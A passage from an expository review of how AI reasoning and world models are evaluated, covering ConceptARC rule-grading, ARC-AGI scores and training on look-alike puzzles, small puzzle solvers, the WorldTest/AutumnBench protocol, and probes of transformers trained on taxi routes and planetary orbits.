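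ConceptARC's puzzles are also meant to be easy for people. Moskvichev and colleagues thought that ARC might be too hard to be useful for research, since testing a system that fails almost everywhere shows little about what it lacks. ARC puzzles also tend to mix several concepts, so a failure on one doesn't show which concept caused it.

A high score on all ten puzzles for a concept is better evidence that the solver learned the concept than a high score on one puzzle. But the solver could get the same score by using a different shortcut for each puzzle. Checking for this requires finding out which rules the solver used.

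### Grading the rule as well as the answer

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, had models state the rule in words along with the output grid. They tested o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model received the puzzles either as digits or as images, with or without the ability to run Python code, and had one attempt per test input. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from the 2023 ConceptARC study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers. These are the percentages of correct grids, with the models at a medium level of reasoning effort:

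| Format | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.1 | 66.0 | 60.2 | – |
| Digits, with Python | 75.6 | 60.4 | 55.0 | – |
| Images | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 73.0 |
| Images, with Python | 29.2 | 5.8 | 6.9 | – |

Going by the score alone, o3 was slightly better than people when it received digits and nearly helpless when it received images.

Beger and colleagues graded each stated rule as intended if it used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. One person graded each rule and a second reviewed the grade. To check the grading, four people independently graded a sample of 192 rules. Pairs of graders agreed on 84.8% of these rules on average, which is good agreement, though some grades still depended on the grader's judgment.

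In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a set of several. Claude stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the colour's digit, and remove the first two, which fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test input. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and take the second smallest. This is a strange way to describe the examples, but it produced the right answer.

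When the models received the puzzles as digits and could use Python, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. Counting only correct grids with the intended rule lowers o3's score from 75.6% to at most 55%.

The human figure is less certain than the others because, for about 19% of the grids that people got right, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to grade. If the ungraded rules resembled the graded ones, the human share of unintended and incorrect rules would be about 9%. If all of them were unintended, which is unlikely but which the data don't rule out, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's.

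People also saw the puzzles in colours, while models saw digits, so people could hardly have sorted anything by digit. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the digit version. They reply that others have used scores on that version to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the scores don't support this claim. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't settle whether models are more inclined than people to use shortcuts or simply saw a version that contains more of them. Evaluators could find out by giving each model the same puzzle several times, with the digits randomly reassigned each time. An answer based on position would stay the same apart from the labels, while an answer based on the order of the digits would often change.

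The rule a model states may also not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether the stated rules matched the output grids, and over 90% of those they examined did. But this check can't show which rule a model used when two rules produce the same grid, as happens whenever an unintended rule gives a correct answer. Claude's rule about the second-smallest digit matched its answer, but so would "take the middle colour". The check is more convincing for Gemini's rule about sorting shapes, because Gemini's wrong answer is hard to explain if it was using the intended rule.

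The researchers also ran 48 of the test inputs three times. Each model's overall rates were stable, but the grade for a particular rule was the same in all three runs only about 55% of the time. A model may use the intended concept on one attempt at a puzzle and a shortcut on the next, so it may be wrong to ask whether it has the concept for that puzzle.

When the puzzles are presented as images, the score understates how often the models infer the intended rule. Gemini stated that rule for 23.5% of the test inputs but produced a correct grid for only 5.8%. So at least 17.7% of its attempts, or about 19% of its wrong answers, paired the right rule with a wrong grid. The same calculation gives at least 15% for o3 and 8% for Claude. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so many of these failures probably came from misreading the image rather than from lacking the concept. HALMA's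 agents had a similar problem when they had to read digits from images, but they did not state rules that could have shown what they knew.

### Ten test inputs for every rule

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models than Beger and colleagues did, but they counted correct grids and did not grade stated rules. They wrote a program that generated 100 new puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects (such as "the objects inside the rectangle") and an action (such as "turn them green"). They then checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test inputs, which makes it much harder for an unintended rule to go unnoticed.

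Of the eight open-weight language models tested, which anyone can download and run, the best was Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten test inputs on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. A benchmark with a single test input per puzzle would have given the model credit for many puzzles whose rule it couldn't apply consistently.

We would expect this pattern from a model that often finds a rule that works on only some inputs. But careless mistakes also lower the stricter score. A model that found the right rule every time but slipped on one grid in twenty would get all ten right on only 60% of the puzzles, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Mondorf and colleagues ran each model three times, so they could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether a model's errors fall on the same inputs each time. They should if the model is using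 a wrong rule, but careless mistakes should vary from run to run.

The scores also vary a lot by concept. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the test inputs for "center" and 73% for "above and below", but only 36% for "same and different" and 33% for counting. The low score for counting may have more to do with how the solver has to show the count than with counting itself. The new puzzles require coloured stripes laid over the input grid, whereas the original puzzles typically used separate bars.

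On average, the eight models solved 54% of the test inputs in the original ConceptARC and 31% in the new version. One possible reason is that the original puzzles have been public since 2023 and may be in the models' training data. But the new puzzles may also be harder, and the models' ranking was similar on both, so the 23-point drop doesn't measure how much the models had memorised.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, VARC, from scratch on the new puzzles. It has about 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), less than a thousandth as many as Qwen3.5-27B. After training on the three examples from each puzzle, it solved 18% of the test inputs and got all ten right on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it solved 77% of the test inputs and got all ten right on 58% of the puzzles, better than any of the language models.

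The comparison with the language models isn't fair, because they had only three examples of each rule. Comparing the two versions of VARC is more useful, and suggests that the network failed mainly because three examples were consistent with too many rules. In the simple model above, an irrelevant feature fits three examples one time in eight, but fits 24 examples only about one time in 17 million. Even the better version of VARC can't do what ARC was designed to measure, because it needs many examples and a round of training to learn a rule that a person can infer from three.

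### Training on puzzles like those in the test

ARC's designers tried to prevent memorisation by making every puzzle different and keeping the puzzles for official scoring private. For several years this seemed to work. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by continuing to train on the examples in each test puzzle, a method called test-time training. A preview version of o3 then scored 88% on another set of unpublished puzzles.

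In March 2025 the organisers, by then called ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles have the same format as the originals, which had been renamed ARC-AGI-1, but their rules are more complex and often have several steps. An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds on average, and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes about 300 seconds.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on its newer benchmark of unfamiliar games, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that keeping test puzzles private no longer protects a benchmark well enough. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this produces millions of puzzles. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, many will be close to something the model has already practised, so it won't have to work out a new kind of rule even though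 it has never seen those exact puzzles. The Foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not.

Its published evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's viewers show 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

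This is very good evidence that Gemini 3 had met ARC material before. A model that hadn't would have had no reason to mention colours, and if it picked two different names at random from a list of ARC's ten colours, it would get both right one time in 90. But this is much weaker evidence of training on millions of synthetic puzzles, because ARC has been public since 2019 and a model could have learned the colours from papers, websites and code that discuss it. The evidence also comes from only one model, and it doesn't show that knowing the colours helped with the puzzle.

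ARC Prize (2025) had been more cautious about the same evidence a few months earlier. The organization believed that this new kind of overfitting was helping models solve the puzzles, but it was "not precisely sure how much".

Other evidence also suggests that training on similar puzzles helps. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, used synthetic puzzles and test-time training, and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary experiments suggesting that models have overfitted to the standard digits in both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The best way to measure the effect would be to give models puzzles that people find as hard as ARC but that differ from it in format and kinds of rules. The more a model relies on practice instead of working out each rule afresh, the more its score should drop on the unfamiliar puzzles.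 The Foundation similarly thinks that the private puzzles in future benchmarks should differ systematically from any public ones.

Even if the Foundation is right, the models may still have concepts. Practising on a million puzzles may be a good way to learn what "inside" and "below" mean on a grid, and the model may be able to use that knowledge in puzzles it hasn't seen. But the score would no longer show that the model can learn a new kind of rule from three examples, which is what Chollet wanted to measure.

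### Scores at the end of 2026

Whatever the mix of practice and adaptation, large models have now nearly solved both sets of puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives these scores for November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% |

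A year earlier, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The two Inkling models' scores show that ARC-AGI-2 still separates weaker models from stronger ones, although it is no longer very informative about the best.

Entrants in the annual ARC Prize competition must publish their code, and their systems have no internet access during the evaluation, so they can't query a commercial model such as GPT-6.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisers announced on December 4 that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed the 85% threshold for the Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. The offline result shows that the largest commercial systems aren't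 the only ones that can solve these puzzles, but it doesn't rule out training on similar puzzles, which entrants can do before they submit.

For example, in another entry, described in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, several copies of an open language model each write and test a program that turns the input grids into the output grids. Another agent then inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Testing a program on the examples is a strong check against rules that don't fit them, but it doesn't help choose between rules that do. In the invented puzzle, a program for the digit rule would pass on all three examples.

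ARC Prize's scoring also partly allows for this ambiguity, because a solver gets two attempts at each test input and needs only one correct grid. A system that can't decide between "remove the lower object" and "remove the object with the smaller digit" could submit both answers and get full credit. People also had two attempts when ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on them, so the second attempt doesn't give models an unfair advantage, but it makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the solver preferred the intended rule.

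The scores are harder to compare with those of people. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that any one person solved them all. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The same post cites a study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them. A model that scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore probably well above the average person, though a group of people can do about as well.

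### Very different systems solve some of the same puzzles

Small neural networks and programs without neural networks can also solve some of the puzzles. They score much lower than the large models, but they make it easier to see what a correct answer requires.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won ARC Prize's 2025 paper award, is a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes another small network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on the public training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles. CompressARC, which came third for the award TRM won, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random values for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of the grids. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition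 is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which uses handwritten detectors for basic patterns, rather than a neural network, to guide a search for short programs that reproduce the examples.

| System | Learns from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | Many puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's network | Many puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20–34% | 4% |
| AlexNot | One puzzle at a time, with handwritten detectors | – | 13.33% |

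The researchers did not all use the same sets of puzzles, so small differences between these scores mean little. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC solves at least a fifth of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles without learning from any other puzzles. It uses only each puzzle's own grids and the inductive biases its designers built into the network. A large model's success on one of these puzzles is therefore poor evidence that it used a concept learned elsewhere, because the puzzle can be solved without one. The model may still have used one, as a person probably would.

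Vakde says that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set also appears in its training set. That makes the benchmark a reasonable test of whether a solver can use familiar concepts in new rules, but not of whether it can form a new concept. A small network trained on many puzzles could score well by using shared concepts or many narrower strategies, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

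Anyone can read the program behind an AlexNot answer, so nobody has to rely on a stated rule that may differ from the one it used. If the program for the invented puzzle removed the lower object, we would know that AlexNot had used the intended rule. AlexNot can apply a concept to a new puzzle and combine it with others, but Case and Danger supplied part of what it needed by writing the pattern detectors that guide its search, much as the other agent's programmer had written "a key opens the door of its colour" into it.

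CompressARC and AlexNot both favour short descriptions, and a preference for simple rules is also one of the assumptions behind ARC. But which rule is shortest depends on the vocabulary available. If "object" and "below" are basic terms, then "remove the lower object" is very short. For a system whose basic terms are rows and cells, "clear the bottom row" is shorter, because the system would have to define an object in terms of cells before it could state the other rule. Beger and colleagues found a similar difference in the wording of rules behind correct answers. People more often used words such as "shape" or "line", and models more often used "cell", "row" or "value". They consider this analysis preliminary, and the digit format probably encouraged the models' choice of words. Still, it suggests that people and models may reach the same answer from different basic terms, and would then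 disagree about puzzles where those terms lead to different rules.

An overall score also doesn't show which puzzles a system solved. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's 2025 entry and report that the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, higher than either system alone. Each system must therefore have solved some puzzles that the other missed. Evaluators could set aside every puzzle that CompressARC or AlexNot can solve and score large models on the rest. They could then give each remaining puzzle ten test inputs, reassigning the digits every time, so that a model would have to find a rule that doesn't depend on the labels and apply it consistently.

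## Letting an agent explore, then questioning it about the environment

Unlike the solver of an ARC puzzle, an agent in an interactive environment can gather its own evidence, and evaluators can then ask it about anything in that environment. In WorldTest, a protocol from Warrier and colleagues, the agent first explores without reward, then must answer a question by acting in a new task based on the same environment. The protocol is meant to test whether the agent has a world model, an internal account of how the environment works that it can use to predict and plan.

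### What a question adds to a reward

An agent trained with a reward only needs to learn what helps it get that reward. In the invented levels with keys and doors, an agent rewarded for reaching the goal tile never has to find out what the blue key does, and a perfect score wouldn't show whether it had. We could also ask whether there is any way into the right-hand room without the yellow key. The answer depends on every possible way in, including those that no agent has tried. Warrier and colleagues use the term "environment-level query" for a question like this, whose answer depends on how the whole environment works and not just on observed runs.

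An agent that explores without a reward can't learn a policy for reaching a goal it hasn't been given yet, so whatever it takes from exploration into the test has to be more general than that policy.

The protocol turns each question into a task with a function

$$\tau: (\mathcal{M}, \xi) \mapsto (\mathcal{M}', R, H)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the base environment, which has no reward, and $\xi$ holds the details of the question, such as which rule will change. The function $\tau$ returns a challenge environment $\mathcal{M}'$, a rule $R$ that scores what the agent sees and does there, and a number of steps $H$. Each type of question has its own $\tau$. Evaluators score only behaviour, so they can give the same test to a person, a language model or a handwritten program without knowing how any of them represents the environment.

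### One environment through all six steps

Warrier and colleagues describe a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. The agent moves a grey probe with the arrow keys. One treasure is visible as a gold cell, and hidden ones appear when the agent clicks on them. A blue bar along the top row works as a distance sensor. Its reading is the squared distance from the probe to the nearest treasure, plus a random error of −1, 0 or 1, and a reading of $d$ fills $d+1$ of the bar's five cells. When the probe is beside the gold cell, the squared distance is at most 1 and the reading is at most 2, so the bar never fills more than three cells.

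Suppose the agent must say when a rule of this environment changes. The details of the change below are invented, but the steps follow the protocol.

1. The evaluators tell the agent the type of question. It learns that one rule will change and that it must say when, but not which rule.
2. The agent explores for as long as it likes and can reset the environment at any time. If it leaves the probe beside the gold cell and waits, it sees the bar vary between one and three cells by itself.
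3. When the agent asks for the test, the protocol picks the details. In this case, the sensor will switch to measuring the farthest treasure as soon as the probe comes to rest beside the gold cell.
4. The agent works out a policy from what it has learned, such as "go to the gold cell and report a change if the bar fills more than three cells".
5. It carries out this policy in the changed environment. The farthest treasure is a long way off, so the bar fills all five cells, and the agent reports that step.
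6. The protocol scores the report.

The correct answer is the first step at which the agent's observations would have been impossible in the original environment. An agent that hadn't noticed the random error might report a change when the bar grew from one cell to three. To avoid this mistake, the agent needs to know what can't happen as well as what usually happens.

The agent knows the type of question before it explores, so it can look for information that helps with that type. It also answers only one question after each exploration. The protocol therefore doesn't show that a single world model can support answers to several kinds of question, although that ability is part of the reason for wanting a world model.

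### AutumnBench

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 grid worlds, including versions of the game Nim, Atari-like games and simulations of growing plants. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance. Each environment has three tasks, for 129 in all:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent steps through a recording in which part of the grid is hidden towards the end, and picks the missing piece from six options.
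- In change detection, it has to find the step at which a rule changes.
- In planning, it has to bring part of the grid into a target configuration, and it can no longer reset.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6. These are the average scores in percent, with a random agent for comparison:

| Agent | Masked-frame prediction | Change detection | Planning |
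|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| Random agent | 16.7 | – | 39.9 |

Humans scored 90.2% across all the tasks. The best of the five 2025 models, o3, scored 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%.

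An agent can get a high score without learning anything. In planning, the random agent, which pressed keys and clicked on cells for up to 1,000 steps, reached the target more often than any of the five 2025 models. The scoring doesn't penalise extra steps, and the models probably stopped much sooner, since Claude 4 Sonnet's whole record of a problem averaged about 13,000 tokens (pieces of text), far too few for 1,000 moves. In nine environments the random agent always succeeded, so success there is no evidence of a world model.

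In masked-frame prediction, each of the two Gemini models picked the right option in 11 of 43 tasks. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

Change detection gives full marks for the right step $t^*$ or the one before it, and nothing for an earlier step. A later step $t$ scores

$$\frac{1.377}{1-\frac{t}{t^*}\,e^{-t/t^*}} - 1.178$$

This is 0.71 if the agent takes twice as long as it should, and it never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer is. Random actions triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average. If an agent acted at random for that long and then always named the last step, it would score at least $0.80 \times 0.2 = 16\%$, which is more than three of the five models scored. Averaged with the other two figures in the bottom row, this gives about 24% for an agent with no knowledge of the rules. So o3's 27.5% is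 weak evidence that it had learned how the environments worked. Claude Opus 4.6's score is much better evidence, except in change detection.

A low score doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model, either. Warrier and colleagues gave another agent the program behind every environment, and it still did significantly worse than the human score on all three types of task. Its planner searched at most ten moves deep, and in change detection it acted at random and compared the two versions. AutumnBench measures whether an agent has a world model and can use it, but can't separate the two.

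### How people and models explored

People reset the environment much more often than the models did. They reset at least once in every environment, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43. People also tended to repeat their earlier actions after a reset. Warrier and colleagues compared a window of actions just before each reset with one just after it, and measured the longest series of actions that appeared in the same order in both, as a share of the window. The average was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

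They conjecture that people use resets as experiments. For example, someone can test whether a click matters by resetting and repeating the same moves without it. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they have shown only an association. People may also have reset to see something again, which the models didn't need to do because they received their full history as text. The models also waited less often than people, but this is harder to interpret because the human version counted a wait whenever someone did nothing for a fraction of a second.

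How the models explored can't explain the whole gap. Warrier and colleagues counted how many of each environment's rules took effect at least once while the agent explored. The average was 92.5% for people and 82.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which still failed about three quarters of the tasks. Within each model, seeing more of the rules correlated only moderately with higher scores (0.29 to 0.40).

The other difference they report is that the models tended to keep using the rules they had inferred even when they noticed that the test contradicted them. In their published example, Claude 4 Sonnet explored a grid with one blue cell. It pressed the arrow keys, saw the cell move, and concluded that the left key moved the cell right and the other three moved it left. It also checked whether anything moved by itself, but it used an action meant for stepping through recordings, and noted that nothing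 happened. In the test recording, the cell moved while nobody pressed anything.

Claude did notice this. It wrote down gravity, then an oscillation, then a steady upward movement, and dropped each one when the next frame didn't fit. In the end it chose the option that best matched where the recorded player had clicked, although it had decided earlier that clicks did nothing. This environment is one of those with chance events, so the cell may have been moving at random, but Claude never considered that. At least in this example, Claude's main problem was that it didn't think of the right kind of rule, rather than that it clung to an old one. The models that rarely considered an AND rule for the blicket machine had a similar problem.

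One way to separate exploration from reasoning would be to give one agent the evidence that another collected. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) does something similar in three text environments. Different models explore for up to 100 steps without a task, and then the same small model attempts tasks with or without the record of that exploration. Because the same model always does the tasks, any difference between the explorers must come from what they found. In AutumnBench, evaluators could give a model the record of a person's exploration and see how much its score rises.

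### How far the comparison with people holds

About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human score. They did this because online participants vary in effort, and they wanted the score to represent an engaged person rather than an average one. In planning and masked-frame prediction, where an answer is either right or wrong, five correct answers out of 20 are enough for a perfect human score, so a problem that most people failed can still count as one that humans solve.

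Each model had only one run per problem. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each planning task, so its expected score from single runs is 30%. If it had 20 runs at each task and evaluators took the 80th percentile, it would score 100% on any task it solved at least five times, which would happen on about 76% of tasks. Real models would gain less, because they nearly always fail some tasks and nearly always solve others. Still, part of the gap between 90% and 28% comes from scoring people and models differently, and the published scores don't show how much.

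The results also depended on the prompt. On 24 of the tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26% with the original prompt and 6% with a version from Anthropic's tool for improving prompts. The other two models compared varied by less than seven points. No prompt brought any of the three above 27%, so better wording alone seems unlikely to close the gap. But because Claude's score changed so much, the ranking of the models isn't reliable.

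Warrier and colleagues also ordered the five models by cost and found that in 18 of the 43 environments, the more expensive models didn't score consistently higher. They take this as a sign that more computation won't remove some limits. The evidence for this is thin, because the models came from different companies and there was only one run per task. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored above zero in two environments where all five models had failed every task, but every model still failed in 12 environments.

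All of these models are now out of date. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer ones with a harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use. In this harness, the model writes its account of the environment as a program. The harness then checks the program against everything the model has observed so far and lists each observation it gets wrong, so the model can't overlook contradictory evidence. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public games with this harness and 19 with a basic one. The harness also raised Claude Fable 5's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 from 58.7% to 99.2%.

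Neither result is from AutumnBench, and the benchmarks they come from both have players pursue a goal while they explore. But it would be surprising if models that can do this still scored only 40% on AutumnBench.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

The agents in WorldTest choose what to observe. A related question is whether a model can learn how an environment works just by predicting records of what others did there. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformer networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "NE", and the networks learned to predict the next turn. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

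The networks usually found the shortest route between two intersections. They also scored nearly 100% on the usual measure, the share of predicted turns that are possible. But a high score on this measure can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 cells high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

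They therefore tested longer continuations. Their compression measure takes two routes that end at the same intersection. Any series of turns that is possible after one route must be possible after the other, so a network makes a mistake if it accepts a series after only one of them. A network accepts a series if it gives every turn in it more than some small probability. The distinction measure takes routes that end at two different intersections and looks for continuations, perhaps "north, north, east", that are possible from one intersection but not the other.

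Let $D$ be the set of all continuations that are possible only from the first intersection, and $B$ the part of $D$ with no unnecessary turns at the end. Let $D_m$ and $B_m$ be the same sets according to the network. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. The random program in the disc game has a recall of 0 because it treats all positions alike.

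By these measures, the networks were far from having learned the map. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from each network's routes, and it included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When forced to take detours, the networks could no longer reliably find a route. Someone who knows a city can continue from wherever a detour leaves them, so detours are a good test of whether a network has learned more than a set of routes.

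### A good map that the network misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of these networks and came to a different conclusion about one of them. Each network was trained on rides that followed shortest paths, shortest paths with the street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, or random walks. The table gives the results for each network. The second column is the share of intersections that the researchers could identify from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time.

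| Training rides | Intersections identified | Compression | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 0.10 | 0.0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 17.1% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 0.52 | 63.1% |

The detour test was severe because, three times out of four, it replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. It stopped doing this only when there were just enough moves left to reach the destination.

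The network trained on random walks had learned an accurate map. Beckmann and colleagues could work out from its activity which intersection a given turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy on intersections they had held out. They also showed that the network used this information. When they edited its activity to represent a different intersection next to the destination, it usually chose the turn that would have been correct from there.

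The network's mistakes came from losing track of where it was. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so a weak signal for the right intersection can activate a wrong one. This happened mostly when a ride had already gone on for a long time and was still far from its destination, which was very rare in training. Intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns. In this respect, the network groups places by their affordances, so a mix-up often leads to a legal turn anyway.

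These findings also change how we should interpret the compression measure. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network represented the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In those 94, the network made its error later, along the continuation. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of detours completed rose from 63% to 72%.

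Vafa and colleagues were right that the networks were fragile, but they were wrong about the cause for the network trained on random walks. Their criticism still holds for the other two, which completed almost no detours and had no comparable map inside them. One of those two was smaller, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the other, trained on altered shortest paths, was as large as the network trained on random walks. The more likely explanation is that a network learns which turns taxis take from efficient trips and where the streets go from aimless ones. This is some support for letting agents explore without a reward.

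Changing the training objective can also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used shortest-path rides and trained the network to predict several turns at once. Compression improved, but precision on the distinction measure fell slightly. The two measures can conflict because a network that treated all routes as ending in the same place would have perfect compression but couldn't distinguish any routes. A second change to the training improved compression further without reducing precision.

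### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict planets' next positions had learned Newtonian mechanics. Its predictions were very accurate. The researchers then used an "inductive bias probe", which gives a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examines how it extrapolates. When the new task was to predict forces, a transformer that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have extrapolated in line with gravity, but the formula that best fitted this one's predictions was a nonsensical law of force. Models that did better on such probes also did better when the researchers trained them further on new tasks that depended on the same world model.

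In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of this failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary code, so the transformer had to learn which bins were close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't have worked out a force that depends on distance.

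Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simple elliptical orbits, using the coordinates themselves and adding noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and measured how well a linear formula could predict different quantities from the network's activity. The measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 when the formula's predictions are perfect.

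| Positions visible | Fit for force | Fit for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's past and continue along it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With two, it computes the force, as Newton would. The reason becomes clear if we write the next position in terms of the last two:

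$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term contains the acceleration $\vec a_t$, which is proportional to the force. A network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to this acceleration to predict well, while one given 100 can do so in other ways.

This shows that a transformer can represent Newton's force, but the researchers had to arrange the task so that there was little else for it to learn. The network with the longer context also predicted better over many steps, so choosing the more accurate model would have meant choosing the one without Newton's law. That network's account of ellipses is coherent and correct for every orbit in the data, but an evaluator who looked only for forces would have missed it.

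Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian network would work in situations very unlike its training, but they didn't test this. They looked for forces inside the network but didn't repeat the original probe, which the Newtonian network might still fail. A good test would be to knock the planet into a new orbit halfway through the recording. The network that sees 100 positions might fit a single ellipse to parts of two orbits, while the Newtonian network would need only two positions from after the knock to predict the next one.

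## Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives agents less help than WorldTest, where they know what type of question is coming. The benchmark is a collection of small video games without instructions. The agent has to work out what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions.

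### What the agent sees and can do

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, or a short series of grids if something on the screen moves. It then chooses one action. The possible actions are five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and each game offers its own selection. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so fast reactions don't help. In the prompt for its official tests, ARC Prize tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply.

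*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one of the public games, ft09. Some of its tiles carry a small pattern that shows which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A player sees only coloured squares and has to discover that some of them show what colours others must be.

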